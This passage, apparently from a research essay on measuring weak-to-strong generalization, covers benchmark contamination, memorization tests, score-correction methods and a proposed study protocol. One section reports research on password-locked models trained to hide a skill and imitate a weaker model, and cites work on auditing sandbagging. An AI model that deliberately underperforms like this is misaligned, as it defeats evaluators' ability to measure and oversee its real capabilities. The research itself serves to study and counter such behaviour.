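Some researchers use random or incorrect rewards to test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not improve the model, and takes this as a sign that the developers had removed test problems from the training data. Yan and colleagues found that incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B, and inferred that Qwen3 was contaminated.

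Neither inference is safe, because random rewards can help on problems a model has never seen and may fail to bring out answers it has memorized. Llama and OLMo also started from much lower scores than Qwen, so they differ from it in skill as well as exposure.

### Separate results for problems the model can complete

A study that has to use an old benchmark can at least report PGR separately for the problems the strong model appears to have memorized and for the rest. To sort them, researchers show the model the first 60% of each problem, as Wu and colleagues did, and record whether it completes the problem word for word. This takes only one short completion per problem. Running the same test on the supervisor would show whether its memorization is affecting the result.

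Researchers should run a contamination detection test before any reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately contaminated a Qwen model with competition problems. A detection test then distinguished seen problems from unseen ones with a score of 91.5, where guessing scores 50. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the test did little better than guessing.

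If PGR is just as high on problems whose text the model can't complete, word-for-word memory of the questions probably doesn't explain the result, though the model may still have memorized some of the answers. A higher PGR on the problems it can complete is harder to interpret, because famous problems may also be easier to solve.

The split also reduces precision. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 273 of the MATH-500 problems but not the other 227. With a 30-point gap in both groups, PGR would have a standard error of about 0.12 in one and 0.14 in the other, so only a difference of about 0.36 or more between the groups' PGRs would be clear.

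### Skills hidden behind a password

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much skill there is to elicit. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. They knew from the model's score with the password how much performance there was to recover.

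In the mathematics experiment, the capable model, DeepSeek-7B-Math, learned to imitate the weak model, Pythia-1B. The experiment used all 12,500 MATH problems, split into separate parts for training the weak model, installing the lock, removing it and testing the result.

Fine-tuning on a few correct solutions from GPT-4 restored nearly all of the hidden performance on MATH. Training on problems from one difficulty range or one group of subjects worked about as well as training on the full mix, so training on easy problems also restored the skill on hard ones. Training on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below the ceiling. Reinforcement learning did much worse on MATH than on coding. On MATH, the locked model began with answers as poor as Pythia's and rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

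A skill hidden this way may be easier to restore than one a model acquired in pretraining but doesn't show. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the lock can be a simple rule, while natural skills may depend on context in more complicated ways. They had also trained the model to do the task well before hiding the skill, which probably left the skill easy to recover. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it in fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

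The password lock doesn't separate recall from skill either. If DeepSeek-7B-Math had memorized MATH answers, the lock hid those too, and a few demonstrations may have brought them back. Researchers would need to test the model on new problems to find out.

Password-locked models are most useful for understanding failures. When an elicitation method fails on an ordinary model, the method may be weak or the model may lack the skill. If the method also fails on a locked model, a missing skill can't explain that failure. Locking a model requires only some fine-tuning and a supply of weak answers, so this is one of the easier checks to run.

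### Correcting contaminated scores afterwards

Another approach keeps the old benchmark and tries to suppress memorized text while the model writes. LNE-blocking, for example, uses the model's uncertainty to estimate how contaminated each question is, and interferes with the output accordingly. Researchers usually judge such methods by whether the contaminated model's average score returns to that of a clean one.

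*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, from August 2026, tested this standard with Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained a clean version on GSM8K's training problems, then trained that version further on 660 of the 1,319 test questions to make a contaminated one. They sampled 50 solutions to each question from both versions to estimate each version's chance of solving it. The table shows how far the contaminated model remained from the clean one, in percentage points. The last column averages the size of the difference on each question, weighting each difficulty level equally.

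| Correction | Gap in average score | Average gap per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| LNE-blocking | 2.4 | 29.3 |
| Weakening neurons suspected of memorization | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| RailCap | 7.3 | 19.1 |

LNE-blocking restored very little on individual questions, although it looks almost perfect by average score. It left some questions too easy for the model and made others too hard. Across the test, these errors came to 10.4 points in one direction and 8.4 in the other, so they nearly canceled in the average.

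RailCap, the paper's own method, waits until the output has followed the model's most likely solution for four tokens in a row, then lowers the next token of that solution to the level of the runner-up. It did best per question but was still off by 19 points. When the researchers contaminated the models with reworded questions instead, LNE-blocking did worse than no correction on all three models they tested.

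These corrections take few resources, but they are a poor basis for PGR, which depends on three scores and would need an accurate correction for each. Suppressing a model's most likely solution can also penalize a model that is confident because it knows how to solve the problem. Nobody has a clean version of Qwen to check the result against.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean's checker verifies that a proof is correct but can't detect whether the model saw the proof in training. A model could therefore pass by translating a published proof into Lean.

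Using a proof checker rules out one kind of recall. A model that remembers only the final answers can get full marks on MATH-500, but it can't pass the checker with those answers alone.

Dekoninck and colleagues use Lean to grade proofs of recent research results, but they still replace the questions every quarter. The best model in their September 2026 set, Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of the 53 statements. They suggest that a future version could ask models to prove or disprove open problems. A successful answer would then be both correct and new, but it would be new because of the choice of problem.

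Formal proofs are hard to use as a control. Someone who knows Lean has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem, and some proof-writing systems cost over $50 per problem. Small open models would probably fail almost all of the proofs.

### A protocol for one weak-to-strong study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a weak model's grading can improve a strong model's skill at school mathematics. The weak model marks the strong model's solutions right or wrong, and the marks serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Two controls are enough: new problems for both training and testing, and a condition with shuffled marks.

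1. Choose two open models and run them on local machines, so that the problems stay private. Use a small pilot to check that the supervisor scores at least 30 points below the strong model trained with correct marks.
2. Have people write 400 problem templates without help from a language model, along with programs that compute the answers. Use 200 templates for training and the other 200 for testing, with ten versions of each test template. At GSM1k's price per problem, this would cost about $60,000, and probably more because templates take longer to write.
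3. Train the strong model with the supervisor's marks, with the same marks shuffled among the solutions to each problem, and with correct marks. Do five runs of each, and fix the number of training steps in advance.
4. Test the supervisor and all 15 trained models on the same 2,000 problems. Estimate the uncertainty from the variation between templates and between runs, since problems from one template are not independent.

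The training problems have to be new as well, so that the supervisor can't mark solutions from memory.

Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of the test problems. The strong model solves 50% after training with shuffled marks, 62% with the supervisor's marks and 75% with correct marks. PGR is (62 − 40)/(75 − 40), or 0.63. If the 2,000 problems give as much information as 540 independent ones and runs typically differ by 4 points, the 95% interval for PGR is about 0.44 to 0.82. The strong model scores 12 points higher with the supervisor's marks than with shuffled marks, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points.

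The researchers could then claim that the supervisor's judgments improved the model's ability to solve problems it hadn't seen, but they could not say how much of that ability the model already had and how much the training taught it. They would not need a memorization test, a search of the training data or corrected scores, because none of the problems existed when the models were trained.

If shuffled marks had raised the score to 60%, PGR would still be 0.63 and the model's skill would be just as real. But the supervisor's judgments would account for only 2 points of the gain, too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.
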